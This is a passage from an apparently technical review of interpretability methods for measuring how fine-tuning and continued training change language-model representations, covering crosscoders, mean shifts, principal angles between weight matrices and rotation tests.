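First, the penalty can erase a weak direction. Suppose f = 1, a concept's direction has length c in the model, and the dictionary learns a direction of length x. Training minimises (c − x)² + λx, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best x is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept of length 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.8. If the same concept has length 0.15 in the base model, it gets no direction there, so the entry looks new in the chat model.

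The second error occurs because the penalty is the same whether one entry holds both directions or two entries hold one each. A concept that both models share can therefore appear as a chat-only entry, while other entries represent it in the base model.

Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how much each chat-only direction helps explain the base model's activations. For Gemma 2 2B, a standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only entries, most of which were not specific to the chat model. A second crosscoder kept only the strongest entries in each batch and did not penalise length. Most of its chat-only entries passed the test.

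These entries also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 of them by how one-sided their directions were, added each half separately to the base model's activations, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Over the first nine tokens, adding the more one-sided half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal output, while adding the other half closed 6%.

About 40% of the second crosscoder's chat-only entries were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A comparison on only ordinary text would miss this part of the change. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even the improved method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations, so it doesn't show whether feature drift is enough to explain what chat models learn.

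### A shift of the average and a turn of the subspace

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. The cosine similarity between activations before and after training never fell below 0.96. However, the cosine similarity between the autoencoder's feature activations at layer 22 before and after training on a logical reasoning task was only 0.56. Chopra attributes the difference to fine-tuning rewriting narrow subspaces.

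A large average activation could also explain much of the similarity. Suppose the average accounts for 90% of the squared length and doesn't change during fine-tuning. If the raw cosine is 0.96, the cosine between the parts that vary from token to token is only (0.96 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.6. High raw cosines therefore don't show that a model's leading subspace has stayed the same.

A moving average is a separate matter. Suppose a base model has activations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on four inputs, so its leading component is the first axis. Fine-tuning could change them in two ways:

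| Change | Leading angle, centred | Leading angle, not centred |
|---|---|---|
| Add (0, 10) to every activation | 0° | 90° |
| Rotate every activation by 30° | 30° | 30° |

The first change shifts the average without changing the shape of the cloud. Adding a steering vector at every position does exactly this at the layer where it is added. If the data isn't centred, the new average dominates the leading direction, which then appears to have turned completely. The shift changes all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount, so the probe still ranks inputs correctly but needs a new threshold. The second change can also alter the ranking.

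Chopra separates the two by subtracting the average change, then finding the main directions of what remains. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variance. At layer 22, the top direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. The concentration at layer 7 could come from a few tokens with very large activations, which subtracting the average doesn't remove.

### Angles between weight matrices

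Several studies of fine-tuning report principal angles between weight matrices, which differ from angles between activations. The leading singular vectors of a weight matrix are the directions it stretches most, whether or not any input lies along them. Suppose training changes a matrix from diag(1.01, 1) to diag(1, 1.01). Its leading singular vector turns by 90°, but its outputs change by only about 1%. Conversely, an activation subspace can turn after a layer whose own weights haven't changed, because changes in earlier layers have altered its inputs.

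Jin and colleagues compared the weights of Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B before and after supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. The singular values changed by at most about 0.005, while the principal angles ranged from 25–30° to almost 90°. They conclude that both kinds of training work by rotating singular vectors, preserving the leading ones and redefining the rest.

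That doesn't follow, because principal angles are always listed from smallest to largest. The first angle need not correspond to the first singular vector.

The study's plotted angles are also suspicious. They are for a matrix that feeds a layer's neurons, and in the Llama model its columns span 4,096 dimensions of a 14,336-dimensional space. For two unrelated subspaces of that size, the Wachter distribution gives a smallest angle of 25° and a largest angle near 90°, which match the reported values. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which could hardly have erased all relation to the base model, so an error in the calculation seems more likely.

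Jin and colleagues also replaced the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrices with the base model's, keeping the fine-tuned singular values. This restored much of the general ability that fine-tuning had damaged. But because the singular values had barely changed, the procedure nearly recreates the base weights, so the result mostly shows that reversing the weight changes from fine-tuning removes their effects.

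*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to linking changes in weights to changes in activations. It adds a penalty for changing how each weight matrix acts between its 768 leading singular directions. In three models from the Llama and Qwen families, the penalty reduced both the angles between weight matrices and the movement of the average hidden state. The study doesn't show whether the activation subspaces rotated less, because a shift in the average doesn't measure rotation.

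Even between weight matrices, comparing singular vectors one by one can exaggerate a change, because the vectors can change while the subspace they span stays the same. Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *CERSA*, hypothesise that fine-tuning preserves the subspace spanned by the leading singular vectors and only recombines the vectors within it. Their training method confines updates to that subspace and still performs well, which shows that such updates are enough to learn many tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning may not stay within the subspace, however.

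### Long training

McCann reports that checkpoints from a single pretraining run can have representations that are rotated relative to each other. In one Pythia-70m run, a sparse autoencoder trained on step 3,000 had an explained variance of 0.91 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on step 143,000. A fitted rotation raised the second score to 0.73.

The rotation was far from random, however. Its distance from the identity was 16.8, compared with 32 for unrelated coordinates. By the formula ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R, its diagonal entries average 0.72. This average would be 1 for identical coordinates and about 0 for unrelated ones, which makes it possible to compare several pairs:

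| Models | Average diagonal entry |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, two seeds | 0.00 |
| Pythia-70m, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | 0.72 |
| Two-layer model, steps 30,000 and 58,000, late layers | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 0.97 |

The last value is Sweeney's measure of how close the fitted rotation is to a signed permutation. The 100% retention suggests that the closest signed permutation is the identity, in which case the measure equals the rotation's average diagonal entry.

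The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Step 3,000 is only 2% of the way through pretraining, whereas Sweeney's descendant models started from models that had finished it. Part of the Pythia improvement may also come from centring rather than rotation, because McCann fitted the rotation to centred activations and the unrotated test may have used uncentred ones.

In the two-layer model, the autoencoder explained 0.90 to 0.95 of the variance across checkpoints without any rotation. The fitted rotation was furthest from the identity at the input embedding, with a distance of 10.4, and McCann concludes that drift is concentrated there. But this model has nine meaningful tokens and a six-dimensional position code, so its centred input embeddings span at most 14 of the 64 dimensions, and the fitted rotation is undetermined in the other 50. Even if the embeddings had not drifted, a rotation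 that was random in those 50 dimensions would be at a distance of about 10 from the identity.

Sweeney's own fine-tuning runs show that low retention doesn't prove that coordinates have moved. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B in a known way and then fine-tuned it. Matching the final model directly to the base recovered 38% of the labels after 200 steps and 28% after 1,500. Matching checkpoints two steps apart and chaining the results recovered 98% after 200 steps and 95% after 1,500.

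The chained labels were also more useful for steering. Vectors moved between runs using these labels had 104% of the effect of the target's own vector after 200 steps and 81% after 1,500, compared with 33% and 18% for direct matching. The original coordinates had therefore kept much of their meaning even where direct matching couldn't find them. Direct matching may have missed them because it had too little text, since these steps used about 500 tokens each, while public descendants needed 36,000 to 99,000 for a stable match.

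### Testing the identity against a rotation

A simple test of whether a particular pair still shares coordinates starts by fitting a Procrustes rotation Q to centred activations as before, leaving out positions with extreme values. It then compares two errors on held-out documents, that of the identity, E_I = ‖X_A − X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖², and that of the rotation, E_Q = ‖X_AQ − X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖².

If E_Q is only slightly smaller than E_I, the rotation gains little and the raw angles can be read directly. For scale, suppose the models differ only by a turn of θ in every direction. Then E_Q is zero and E_I = 2(1 − cos θ), which is 0.03 for 10° and 0.27 for 30°. A gain of 0.03 therefore corresponds to a general turn of about 10°, which couldn't explain raw angles of 40°. For Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sweeney's figures give E_I = 1.97 and E_Q = 0.85, a gap clearly too large for the raw angles to be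 read directly.

A pair of models can pass this test even when their coordinates differ. With too few texts, the fitted rotation overfits and fits held-out data poorly, so the identity map looks good by comparison. Rotating one model's activations by a known 10° and rerunning the test shows whether it can detect a difference of that size. The test may also miss a rotation among low-variance directions, because the errors give most weight to high-variance ones. A comparison of hundreds of components therefore needs a separate test on the low-variance components alone.

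A large gain from fitting a rotation is harder to interpret. The coordinates may have rotated, or fine-tuning may have rotated the representation within the same coordinates, as feature drift would. Fitting a rotation removes both effects, so it could hide the change a researcher wants to measure.

The token embeddings can help separate these cases, because a rotation of the whole stream would rotate them too and would have to be the same at every layer. If the embeddings of common tokens have barely moved but a rotation fitted at layer 20 improves the alignment a lot, the coordinates probably haven't changed. In that case, the raw angle at layer 20 is the one to report.
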